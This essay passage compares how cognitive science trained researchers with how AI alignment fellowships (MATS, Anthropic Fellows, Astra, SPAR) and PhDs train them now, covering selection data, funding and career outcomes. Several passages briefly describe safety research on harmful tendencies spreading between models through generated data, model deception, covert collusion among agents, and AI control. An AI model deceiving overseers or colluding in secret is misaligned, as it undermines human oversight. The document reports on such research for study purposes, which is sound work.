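Bender, who has a background in anthropology, accepted that the field was badly underrepresented but thought the data exaggerated the problem. Anthropologists who study cognition often work in other departments, so counting affiliations misses some of them. They also write more books than psychologists do. One anthropological article in *Cognitive Science* cited 51 sources. More than half were anthropological, but only two of those had appeared in anthropology journals, so counting citations by journal would miss nearly all of anthropology's influence on the article.

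Bender then examined the society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*. Between 2009 and 2018, 12 per cent of the contributions to its themed collections dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. But the journal's editors seek out authors from outside the mainstream, so this is better evidence of what the editors wanted than of what most cognitive scientists do.

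None of these objections affects the finding about degrees. Bender found the data on curricula and professors especially discouraging because a field's future depends so much on training. Núñez and colleagues again stressed "a striking absence of a consistent curriculum" in their response to the commentaries, *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin’* (2020).

Stillings had seen "a strong family resemblance" among programmes in 1993. Both descriptions can be right, because programmes can cover the same subjects without requiring the same courses. Stillings taught in one of the programmes and wanted more money for all of them, but still thought their core content varied too much.

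### Whether the founders wanted one discipline

Gentner's main reply was that cognitive science was never supposed to have a single theory. Gentner sent the article to Norman and Collins and asked whether it described their intentions. Norman replied that he had "most definitely" not expected a single coherent view, and that no discipline has one. Collins had simply thought that people in artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics were working on related problems and could use a journal.

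We can't infer what everyone involved intended from two men's recollections forty years later. Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science*, agreed that many early researchers had never intended to create a coherent field. But *A Cognitive Reformation*, another commentary, accepted that the goal had been an interdisciplinary field, as did *Where is Cognitive Science Now?*, by the organisers of a later symposium at the society's conference. The founders probably wanted different things, and most of them did not have to decide, because a journal and a conference can do without a shared theory, whereas a degree programme needs at least a list of courses.

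Gentner's stronger argument is that cognitive science would have missed a change in the 1980s, and several later ones, if it had settled on a fixed framework early on. When neural networks challenged the older symbolic models, the journal and the conference accepted papers on them, and the two sides attacked each other fiercely in both. The field ended up with a broader idea of how a mind might represent things.

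The 1993 workshop report gives this argument some support. Early undergraduate courses often presented symbol manipulation as the field's unifying idea. A national curriculum written in 1980 would almost certainly have done the same, and teachers would have had to rewrite much of it within a few years. Even without a national curriculum, teachers had trouble because most had trained before the new research on networks and the brain began.

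Schunn defended variety among departments as well as among theories. Johns Hopkins was strong in linguistics, Central European University in neuroscience and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in psychology. No department can be good at everything, so it makes sense for each to specialise. Variety also means that if funding for neuroscience collapsed, only some departments would suffer. Schunn added that psychology would fail the same test of coherence. Psychologists have studied forgetting since the nineteenth century and still disagree about whether memories mainly decay or interfere with one another.

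This is a good defence of departments, but it helps their students less. Without reading the transcript, an employer can't tell whether an applicant with a cognitive science degree has studied statistics, syntax or the brain. Psychology has unsettled theories too, but its graduates have a much better-known degree and many more departments to apply to.

### Whether students needed a common core

Despite this disagreement, cognitive science does well on several tests of durable research capacity. San Diego's department has outlasted Sloan's money and its founders. Norman left for Apple in the 1990s and Elman died in 2018, but in June 2026 Padden's *A key chapter in AI began here* described a working department. According to UC San Diego, one alumnus finished his doctorate in 1979, before the department existed, and he and Pamela Samuelson later gave it $4 million for four permanently funded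 professorships.

Some of the field's trainees later built their own programmes. According to UC Merced's *CIS History*, two postdoctoral researchers with very different backgrounds, Teenie Matlock from Stanford and Jeff Yoshimi from San Diego, began planning a programme for a new campus at Merced in 2004. They designed its first undergraduate courses on an air force base before the campus opened. They could adapt what they knew to a new place without waiting for agreement on a national syllabus.

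Cognitive science's methods spread so widely that the field became harder to distinguish from psychology. Psychologists now build detailed computational models and write freely about mental structures, which behaviourists would not have allowed. Rosenbloom and Forbus think this is partly why cognitive science and cognitive psychology have such similar aims. The ability to combine methods from several disciplines is much harder to pass on, and whether students learn it still depends on who teaches at their university.

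Teaching also changed with the research. By 1993 San Diego's compulsory courses covered neural networks and neuroscience, two subjects the field had once treated as marginal. A department with its own courses could make such a change itself, while a shared programme had to either wait for other departments or find the time and money to develop a new course.

Cognitive scientists trained researchers and built institutions without an agreed core curriculum, but students had to spend time connecting separate courses and explaining their degrees. Stillings proposed that programmes first experiment, then share what worked, and only later ask the society to recommend a small common core. He thought the field might need two or more versions of it. Twenty-six years later, Núñez and colleagues still found no consistent curriculum.

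Such a core would not have required a common theory. The most common requirement in the 1993 survey was statistics and experimental design, followed by programming, so teachers who disagreed about the nature of the mind already agreed on some of the skills needed to study it. *Curriculum 68*, the computing syllabus, drew on similar agreement, but it was for departments that controlled their own degrees and soon had more students than they could teach. Most cognitive science programmes had few students and relied on other departments' courses, so they would have struggled to adopt even a good national syllabus.

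## Alignment research fellowships

Newcomers to alignment often start with a fellowship that lasts only a few months, whereas cognitive scientists trained most of their successors through university degrees. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, calls mentored programmes the most common route into a research role for people outside the field. The largest and best known is MATS, a nonprofit that began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program and works mainly from London and Berkeley, California.

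### From application to a job

In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS reported 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years. The mentors came from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. The programme usually lasts 12 weeks, but the first autumn programme, from September to December 2026, lasted 10 because MATS was moving to three cohorts a year.

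Applicants to MATS first fill in a form, which takes an hour or two. Those who get further take tests and apply to "streams", each run by a mentor or a small group of mentors. Successful applicants then work full time on one project, which the mentor has usually suggested or helped to shape, and meet the mentor about once a week. A research manager on MATS's staff also checks on their progress and helps them plan, so the mentor can spend more of the meeting on the research.

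MATS pays fellows a stipend and covers housing, meals, travel and computing. In summer 2026, fellows received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. For winter 2027, MATS offered a stipend of $6,400 a month and, in technical subjects, a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month, which comes to about $44,000 over 12 weeks. The maximum computing budget for technical fellows has therefore grown from less than the stipend to more than twice the stipend.

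About 75 per cent of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, still fully funded, for a total of 9 to 15 months. This gives them a chance to choose their own problems, which students on the three-week phage course did not have.

After that, some take jobs at AI companies or nonprofits, and others start organisations, work independently or begin a doctorate. MATS now also runs a salaried residency for researchers with their own long-term plans. According to Larkin, it lasts 6 to 24 months, pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 people annually.

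### How other programmes differ

Anthropic runs its own fellowship, in which its researchers pitch ideas and fellows choose among them. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic does not require a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, and its fellows have included physicists and mathematicians. Over 35 per cent of past fellows later joined the company to work full time on safety, so Anthropic also recruits through the programme.

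Fellows can produce a striking result in four months. In one project, they took a language model with a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even when the data was carefully filtered, but only between models built on the same base model. A fellow could do this kind of experiment without agreeing with the mentor about what alignment requires.

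The Astra Fellowship is a five-month programme run by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. It is for people who are moving into full-time safety work or want to found an organisation, and it requires no previous experience in the field. According to PulseAugur's *Astra fellowship cultivates AI safety strategists and implementers*, a machine-written summary, the fellowship aims to train people to identify critical problems and carry out solutions from start to finish. If so, Astra places more emphasis on judgement than a programme in which mentors supply the problems.

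SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and online, so students and people with jobs can take part. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reported spending eight hours on the application and one hour on interviews for an unpaid place. Each project had its own essay questions, but applicants did not need references.

| Programme | Length | Mentors | Money for fellows | Intended trainees |
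|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, full time | Researchers from companies, government and nonprofits | $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing | People with research potential, including some new to machine learning |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, full time | Anthropic's researchers | A stipend, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Engineers and researchers from quantitative fields |
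| Astra | 5 months, full time, in person | Researchers from several safety organisations | $8,400 a month, plus computing | People changing career or founding organisations |
| SPAR | About 3 months, part time, online | Academics and other researchers who propose projects | Unpaid | People gaining early research experience |

Other programmes fall between these. Pivotal, in London, offers nine weeks of full-time research and a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000. According to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, most fellows finish a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, and about 70 per cent of recent fellows got an extension.

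The full-time programmes are hard to enter. Larkin passes on estimates that they accept 3 to 10 per cent of applicants, while part-time programmes accept about 20 per cent. The estimate for Anthropic's programme is 1.6 per cent. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* treats SPAR as a place for first research projects and puts MATS, Astra and Anthropic's programme at the most competitive stage. Its author made these placements with an AI model's help and calls them "somewhat vibes based".

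Some people move up from one programme to the next. *Where do AI safety fellows go* draws on 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships. Of the 218 who had been at MATS, 33 had done another fellowship first and 15 did one afterwards. The figure of 33 is probably too low, because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. Across all nine fellowships, 11 per cent of people did another one afterwards. The compiler thought this inefficient, but a reader compared it to a student interning at several companies, which seems a fair comparison when the second mentor teaches something new.

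### Which research agendas fellows learn

Fellows spend most of the programme on one project, so the choice of projects largely determines what the next researchers will know. Pranjal Garg, who was applying to such programmes in 2026, describes fellowship projects as "more like a bet than a menu". *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a survey Garg published that December, collects the public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labels each entry by theme. One theme Garg singles out is mechanistic interpretability, which traces a network's behaviour to its parts. These lists show what mentors are offering, but not how many people will learn each subject, since one mentor may take five fellows and another only one.

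Projects vary widely even within a single programme. SPAR listed 137 for spring 2026. In one, computer scientists at Berkeley aimed to detect internal signs of deception in a model and stop the model before it acted. Another was about what regulators who screen orders for synthetic DNA could learn from other industries. Anthropic's fellows can work on AI control, which aims to prevent a system from doing harm even if it has harmful goals, or on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. They can also study AI security, or whether models have welfare that matters.

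MATS controls its mix of research mainly through its choice of mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but there were only 80 places. MATS asked 12 advisers from nonprofits, AI companies, policy institutes and funders to rate the applicants. It accepted those with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and some with ratings between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. Applicants who worked on evaluations or on oversight and control were more likely to be accepted than those who worked on interpretability. The accepted mentors then chose the fellows, and often the projects.

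MATS calls this arrangement a "chain of trust". It lets a small staff support research they are not qualified to judge, much as ARPA's managers relied on people they knew. One reader objected that outsiders could not judge the advisers from general descriptions, and asked MATS to name them. The objection has some force, because an adviser with a blind spot could keep out a whole line of research, and a rejected mentor would not know whom to argue with. The rule for lower-rated applicants is a sensible partial remedy.

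Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, has defended this variety. He says that since summer 2022 MATS has tried to "parallelize" the field as far as the supply of mentors and talented newcomers allows. He argues that if very capable AI may arrive soon, researchers have to try many approaches at once because they do not have time to test them one after another. Kidd accepts that with more time, slower and more careful work would make sense, because rapid growth brings risks. The case for parallel research therefore depends partly on a forecast of when very capable AI will arrive, which alignment researchers also dispute.

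In the introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd on The Cognitive Revolution, the host concludes that even the best-informed people disagree so much that only a portfolio of research bets is defensible. Kidd writes in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that about half of the technical research at MATS is basic and half is applied. He preferred that balance, but still funded PIBBSS, a fellowship with more speculative projects, because existing institutions neglected such work.

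The supply of mentors limits how many subjects a fellowship can cover. Kidd thinks that producing a researcher takes a long time and often needs an apprenticeship with one of a small group of mentors, including "illegible knowledge transfer", which means passing on tacit knowledge. If only ten people can teach a subject well, a programme cannot double the number of subjects without giving some fellows a less experienced teacher.

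A portfolio also protects the field better than it protects any one fellow. If eight of ten approaches fail, the field still has two that work, but most of the fellows have spent their training on something that did not. Interpretability shows how quickly an agenda can change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explained that a Google DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chose problems that bore directly on making advanced AI go well. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not put into words.

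Someone who learned the older approach at MATS in 2023 would still know how to examine a network's internal activity, a skill both teams need. New fellows can follow the change almost immediately, without waiting for a revised curriculum, because they work on whatever their mentors now think is important.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

*MATS fellow selection* (10 May 2026), an unsigned analysis of data from five cohorts, gives the most detailed evidence on selection. Its summaries sometimes contradict its tables, so the tables deserve more trust.

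About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest against written criteria. About 600 reached the last stage, in which each stream ranked its own applicants.

For experimental research, half of the score came from research skill, 35 per cent from technical skill and 15 per cent from soft skills. MATS reduced the research part for people whose experience did not match their chosen streams, by 15 per cent if it was in an adjacent area and by 40 per cent if it was distant. Suppose two applicants would both get 4 for everything. The one with directly relevant experience scores 4, and the one from a distant field scores:

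0.50 × (4 × 0.6) + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 4 = 3.2

This is reasonable if the aim is to finish a paper in 12 weeks. But Max Delbrück would have lost 40 per cent of his research score when he applied to work on fruit flies, and Warren Weaver's officers looked for people who would score badly under this formula. MATS itself advertises for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook".

In earlier cohorts, many applicants also took CodeSignal's general programming test. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70 to 78 per cent of the time. Yet in three successive cohorts, the scores barely correlated with the ratings mentors later gave their fellows. The unnamed analyst calls this a paradox and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

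The recommendation may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because of range restriction. Mentors rate only the people who got in, and those people mostly did well on the test. Height helps in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it is a poor guide to who scores most. A standard formula shows how large the effect can be. Let *r* be the correlation among all applicants, and let *u* be the spread of scores among those admitted, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants. The correlation among those admitted is then:

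r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If a test's scores have a correlation *r* of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and fellows' scores vary only a third as much as applicants' scores, the correlation among fellows, *r′*, is about 0.19. The test would explain 25 per cent of the differences in performance among all applicants but less than 4 per cent among fellows. In a cohort of about 60, a correlation of 0.19 is hard to distinguish from zero.

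The way mentors choose applicants can weaken the correlation further. Someone who gets in despite a poor coding score has probably impressed the mentor in another way, perhaps with an excellent paper. If they then do well, the test looks useless, even though a typical applicant with the same score might have struggled.

The data suggest that MATS would gain little by preferring the best coders among the people it already admits. They cannot show what would happen if it dropped the coding test and admitted many more weak coders. The analyst mentions severe range restriction when discussing a different test, but not when advising MATS to drop the coding test. MATS could learn more by admitting a few promising applicants each year without looking at their coding scores.

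The same problem affects the broader finding that applications predict performance poorly. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, part of the analysis, reports that application data explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in cohorts of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. Its text gives the share as below 25 per cent, which is true of only the first cohort. But even the two higher figures probably overstate how well applications predict ratings. Those calculations used at least seven pieces of information about each fellow, and seven random numbers would explain about 12 per cent of the variation among 60 people by chance.

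The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a fellow who scored well on one usually scored well on all of them. The analyst suspects a halo effect, in which a mentor's general opinion of a fellow affects every score. A fellow's performance must also depend on the project and the mentor, neither of which can be judged from an application.

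MATS has tried to test research taste directly. In an optional exercise for summer 2026, applicants judged an imaginary line of research. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, another part of the analysis, covers the 393 who took it. Of those who exceeded expectations, 47 per cent were ranked by at least one stream, against 12 per cent of those who fell below them. The results had almost no correlation with the main application score, so the exercise was measuring something else. It is uncertain whether that was taste, since 24 people whom MATS caught misusing AI tools scored as highly on average as the top group. The analyst had no ratings yet for the fellows who got in, so could check the exercise only against mentors' preferences among applicants.

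### What fellows do afterwards

MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that about 10 per cent have co-founded organisations in the field. It does not state how many people the first figure is based on. Its most detailed published survey, from 2024, covered alumni of the first four programmes, of whom 72 (46 per cent) responded. Of the respondents, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78 per cent.

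These people are in different positions. One alumnus had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue with. The missing replies matter even more. Of about 157 alumni, 56 are known to have been working on alignment, so the true share could range from 36 per cent, if none of those who didn't reply were, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who have left a field are probably less inclined to answer its surveys.

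Later figures have the same weakness. A 2025 survey drew 123 replies, equal to about 28 per cent of the 446 fellows MATS counted a few months later. The LinkedIn study also found that about 80 per cent of former fellows were still in AI safety. Its compiler classified them quickly, partly with AI tools, and estimated that the profiles covered between a third and a half of all alumni. People who had changed career would have less reason to mention the fellowship on their profiles. All three sources put the share at roughly 80 per cent, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they are likely to miss the same people.

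Publications are easier to check, because nobody has to answer a questionnaire. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a list of alumni and their papers. The list includes 75 people whose latest cohort was one of the two in MATS's sixth round, and 57 of them had published at least once. Only 12 of the 87 people from the ninth round had published, but they had had about six months to do so, compared with about two years for the sixth. In the 2024 survey, the most common publication was a post on the web forum LessWrong, so a count of publications includes very different kinds of work.

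None of this shows how much difference the fellowship made. Someone who beats 17 other applicants might well have become a researcher anyway, and Kidd describes many of the applicants MATS rejects as very proficient. As with the phage course, nobody has published a comparison with similar people who did not attend. MATS is unusually well placed to make one. For summer 2026 it put about 63 applicants on a waiting list, and those who never got a place must closely resemble the weakest of those who did. Following both groups for five years would reveal more about the fellowship's effect than another survey of alumni.

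Until then, the best evidence of an effect is what alumni believe. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, though only 8 per cent thought the programme had made the publication much better. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, believes the company "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. He has since returned to the programme as a mentor, a small sign that it can produce supervisors as well as researchers.

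The 2025 survey asked MATS alumni how the program had helped. The unsigned analysis used 106 of the replies, and alumni could evidently name more than one benefit.

| Benefit | Alumni who named it |
|---|---|
| Greater research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

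Skill is the most frequently mentioned benefit, although the accompanying summary puts connections and résumés first. The summary's ranking holds only if the résumé, connections and reference are counted together, which gives 75 mentions. Both kinds of benefit help the person who gets a job, but a new skill adds to what the field can do, while a better résumé may only decide which of two capable people is hired. In MATS's 2024 survey, alumni also credited the programme with research or technical skills more often than with career credentials, by 49 to 38 per cent.

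That survey also suggests that the skill came from mentors and other fellows. In it, 72 per cent of respondents said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or added significant value, and 82 per cent said the same of the other fellows. The least useful mentors had little time or little experience of mentoring. One alumnus most valued "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", and another called learning about the field "an osmosis process". But one person came away feeling out of place in the field, and another would probably have become a better engineer by staying in an ordinary job.

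A fellowship can also prepare people for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, whether or not it makes them safer. Three alumni of the first four programmes told MATS they were working on capabilities. Two were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, although one of them combined this with alignment work. The third was helping start-ups meant to improve safety, so the label does not fit all three equally well.

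MATS found three alumni working on capabilities, but its headline figure was 1.4 per cent, or one person in 72, because two of the three replied too late for the statistics. Including them raises the figure to 4 per cent. The report at first listed five people, but MATS removed two who had not finished the programme in the period it covered. The true number could be higher, since people who have left safety for capabilities may not want to tell the programme that trained them.

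## Doctoral training in alignment

A doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country, whereas a MATS fellow who gets the extension usually finishes within 15 months. Doctoral students have time to learn a method thoroughly, choose a problem of their own and, often, teach undergraduates. They finish with the degree that universities normally require of professors, who supervise the next doctoral students. But they give up years of higher pay, and they may miss the period when their research would have mattered most.

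### A problem of one's own

Fellows usually take their project from a mentor. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, a doctoral student's collection of advice, tells students to write a research agenda that differs from their supervisor's. The agenda should explain why the research matters, how it relates to other people's work and where each project fits. Students should set aside at least a day for a first draft and keep returning to it. The thesis should contain two or three major contributions.

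Some of the advice comes from people who shaped early computer science, including Richard Hamming's warning against working on unimportant problems and Allen Newell's list of types of thesis, one of which is a negative result. Students should also answer the questions made famous by George Heilmeier, who directed ARPA in the 1970s, by explaining without jargon what they are trying to do and naming the "exams" that would show whether it is working. Stanford's researchers disliked having to meet ARPA's milestones, but a student with several years to work and little supervision may welcome some milestones.

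The student also has to decide which part of a project to do first. It can be better to start with the part that has the highest chance of failing per month of work than with the easiest part, which is where many people start. Suppose one part takes a month and has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and another takes four months and has a 60 per cent chance. A student who starts with the short part will spend an average of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 months before finishing both or giving up, while one who starts with the long part will spend an average of 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.4 months. A fellow with 12 weeks would not have time for the long part.

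Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI, thinks a doctorate is excellent preparation for becoming a "research lead", someone who generates research ideas, filters them and decides how to respond to results. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) argues that students learn this from frequent feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell straight away whether it is promising. A student who proposes one idea a week would get about 26 judgements in those six months. Students can also learn to predict what other professors and senior students will think. Eventually they will disagree with their supervisor, which Gleave takes as a sign that they are becoming research leads.

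This works only if the supervisor has good judgement, and alignment has few accepted results against which a student could check that judgement. One reader of Gleave's post objected that many doctorates teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave agreed that such laboratories exist and advised applicants to ask a supervisor's current students hard questions. But Gleave thought that even an ordinary doctorate teaches useful habits, such as comparing a result with a baseline, repeating an experiment from different random starting points and reporting confidence intervals. In Gleave's experience, safety researchers without a doctorate or close mentoring often skip these steps. Gleave admitted that students who do well under poor supervisors might do so because the admissions process picks capable people.

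### Places and money

Doctoral students in alignment are harder to count than fellows. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, but gives no figure for doctorates. Most alignment students belong to ordinary university departments, and a thesis may be only partly about safety, so any total would depend on which theses counted as safety research. The fellowships that funders reserve for these students are easier to count.

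One of these is the Vitalik Buterin fellowship, which pays tuition for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year in the US, UK or Canada, and $10,000 towards research costs such as travel and computing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. A technical fellow at MATS in winter 2027 can spend more than $10,000 on computing in one month. The Buterin stipend is also no higher than the $40,000 a year that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid in an earlier AI fellowship, for which GradFund, a funding guide at Rutgers University, lists a deadline in October 2019.

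The Future of Life Institute lists 15 Buterin fellows, six of them at Berkeley. Eight are in the class of 2022, three in the class of 2023, and two each in the classes of 2024 and 2025. Their research has to address catastrophes that could end or permanently limit humanity's future. A student could study how to stop AI systems from deceiving their overseers, for example, but work on making self-driving cars safer would not normally qualify.

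Some of the fellows have worked together across universities. Stephen Casper at MIT, Xin Cynthia Chen at ETH Zurich and Usman Anwar at Cambridge co-wrote a 2023 paper with other researchers on the limits of training models with human feedback. Another fellow from the class of 2022, Zhijing Jin, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where she runs a laboratory. Her career is one example of how such a fellowship can lead to a post that involves training others.

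The Buterin fellowship also tries to keep its students independent of AI companies. Fellows must agree to give half their gross pay to charity if they take a job, even on a safety team, at a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing. The institute believes that taking such a job does net harm if the company is racing to build very capable AI and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The condition may keep some researchers in universities and nonprofits, but it will put off students who want to keep both careers open.

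The institute is not taking applications in autumn 2026 because it wants to reassess the programme, and it has given no date for reopening it. It has also paused its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*. Alignment students who rely on reserved funding therefore have fewer places to apply this year.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems and people, has changed what its PhD fellowship pays for. It offered students in its first cohort up to $40,000 a year for living costs, plus tuition, for as long as they kept working on cooperative AI. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that the foundation chose 14 of 240 applicants, about 6 per cent. All 14 get budgets for conferences, computing and wellbeing, but only "Scholars", who ranked in the top 1 per cent of applicants (which would be two or three people), get up to $40,000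 a year for living costs.

The next round, the *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, is open until 20 December 2026 and offers similar budgets, so for most students the fellowship supplements a doctorate that someone else is paying for. For example, Annie Ulichney, a 2026 fellow studying statistics at Berkeley, also has a fellowship from the National Science Foundation. Coefficient Giving also considers funding graduate study in machine learning for people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

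The 2026 fellows' topics vary. One fellow will look inside models for the circuits that let several AI agents coordinate in secret. Another will have agents do research and development together, with decoy agents among them to test whether the others will collude. The fellows include students of computer science, statistics, cognitive science and information.

### Who supervises the students

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, when most academics still considered alignment a fringe subject. Alignment has since become far more popular. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard interpretability researcher and incoming Boston University professor, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it was a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students".

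Transformer reports that students' demand for advisers pushed some researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, towards mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A supervisor who came to alignment this way may know less about its arguments but more about earlier methods. That knowledge could be useful, since language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing techniques from language research.

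Applicants have to work out for themselves which departments are strong. In the comments on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (Chughtai, 2024), one person recommended Berkeley, Toronto and universities in Boston, but thought that a supervisor with similar interests mattered more than the university. Stephen McAleese listed five British centres for doctoral training, including one in safe and trusted AI at King's College London, and put their acceptance rate at about 10 per cent.

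The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 fellows give some idea of how supervision works. Nine of the 14 describe themselves as doctoral students, and four of these name two supervisors. Two others work with Jakob Foerster at Oxford. The fellows seem to have contact with companies and institutes mostly through separate visits and jobs. Three of the 14 have been at MATS, including Aashiq Muhamed, a Carnegie Mellon student who has attended twice and previously spent four years at Amazon. Others have worked with Microsoft, Google or Anthropic.

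Gleave recommends such visits because a doctorate trains students to predict whether an experiment will work but does little to help them judge whether the result matters for safety. A student whose department has nobody else working on alignment could learn to judge this at a workshop, in a shared office or on a company's safety team. This is close to the compromise cognitive scientists reached, in which a student masters one discipline and learns to work with others.

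### Whether to take a doctorate or a job

Gleave accepts most criticisms of doctorates but thinks "the other options are usually worse than PhDs" for people who want to lead research. Company engineers often carry out other people's ideas, and independent researchers usually have no mentor. Chughtai calls a doctorate "the world's default program for training researchers" and stresses that it offers about as much freedom as independent research, with much steadier funding. It should particularly suit someone who keeps thinking that established researchers are "wrong and misguided".

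*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit an AI safety doctorate in Germany, argues for going straight to work. In a company, researchers hear about safety problems immediately and can try out solutions where they are needed. The writer thinks academics tend to "invent a problem, convince themselves it's important" and work on it for years. Students may work alone, see their supervisor once a week and wait months to find out whether a project has succeeded. Many become unhappy, and their papers often have no effect outside universities.

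These two accounts agree more than their titles suggest. The writer who quit thinks students build research taste by having the freedom to try ideas and watch them fail, and that a great mentor matters more than the type of institution. Gleave advises people who only want to become strong contributors to experiments to join a good engineering team. The choice therefore depends heavily on the supervisor or manager. Gleave thinks an engineering job at a leading safety nonprofit is probably better than a doctorate at a weak university where nobody works on safety.

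Limited access to models is a more general disadvantage of universities. Transformer put the computing cost of training a frontier model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Gleave told the publication that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models. But he added that access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more access than academics.

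Much alignment research doesn't require training a frontier model. Bhalgat's *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* lists theory, probing models for alignment and designing benchmarks among the subjects that still suit universities. A commenter under *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* made a similar point about interpretability and small amounts of extra training on existing models, but had regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power. A method that works on a small model still needs someone with a larger budget to test it on a large one.

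Companies restrict research in other ways. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected a refusal might not start a project. A professor can usually publish an unflattering result, but students need papers that reviewers will accept, and reviewers may prefer a fashionable subject to an important one. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* suggests doing some popular projects so that other researchers become more willing to listen to the student's own ideas. It warns students not to start believing that the popular projects are the important ones.

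Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Researchers can post papers online sooner, but Transformer has raised the concern that a small community of friends and colleagues with shared funders will then go unchallenged. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is part of that community. University departments bring in critics and money from outside it, which may be worth some delay.

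### How long the field can wait

The case for a doctorate also depends on when transformative AI (AI that changes society on a vast scale) might arrive. Gleave considered five years of training unattractive if transformative AI was likely within five years, but much more attractive if it was ten years away. A reader pointed out that "within ten years" could mean next year. The reply was that a doctorate might still be worthwhile if it made someone's later research, say, three times as good.

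A simple model can test that reply. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, if it has not arrived already, and has an even chance of arriving within *h* years. Suppose also that only research done before then counts, and that the five years of the doctorate produce nothing useful. The doctorate is then worthwhile only if it multiplies the value of the student's later research by more than:

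2^(5/*h*)

The later research has to be 1.4 times as valuable if *h* is ten years, and 5.7 times as valuable if *h* is two years. A threefold improvement is enough only if *h* is more than about 3.2 years.

The model undervalues doctorates in one respect, because students spend most of their time on research, some of which may be useful immediately. But Gleave and Chughtai both wrote in 2024, and anyone who has since come to expect transformative AI sooner should find the wait harder to justify.

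Students can also leave early. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin it was "completely false" that people need to finish a PhD. Nanda sees a doctorate as a place to gain skills until something better comes along. Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers by age 26. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* mentions that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree, so people can supervise research outside universities without one.

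The field as a whole has a stronger reason to want some students to finish. A safety organisation that loses one applicant can often hire another who cares about safety, but a doctoral place that an alignment student gives up may go to someone with no interest in alignment. If the alignment student becomes a professor, the university may pay for alignment supervision for decades. Students who leave for good jobs may do more useful work in the next few years, but they will not usually be able to become professors.

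### When AI professors leave for companies

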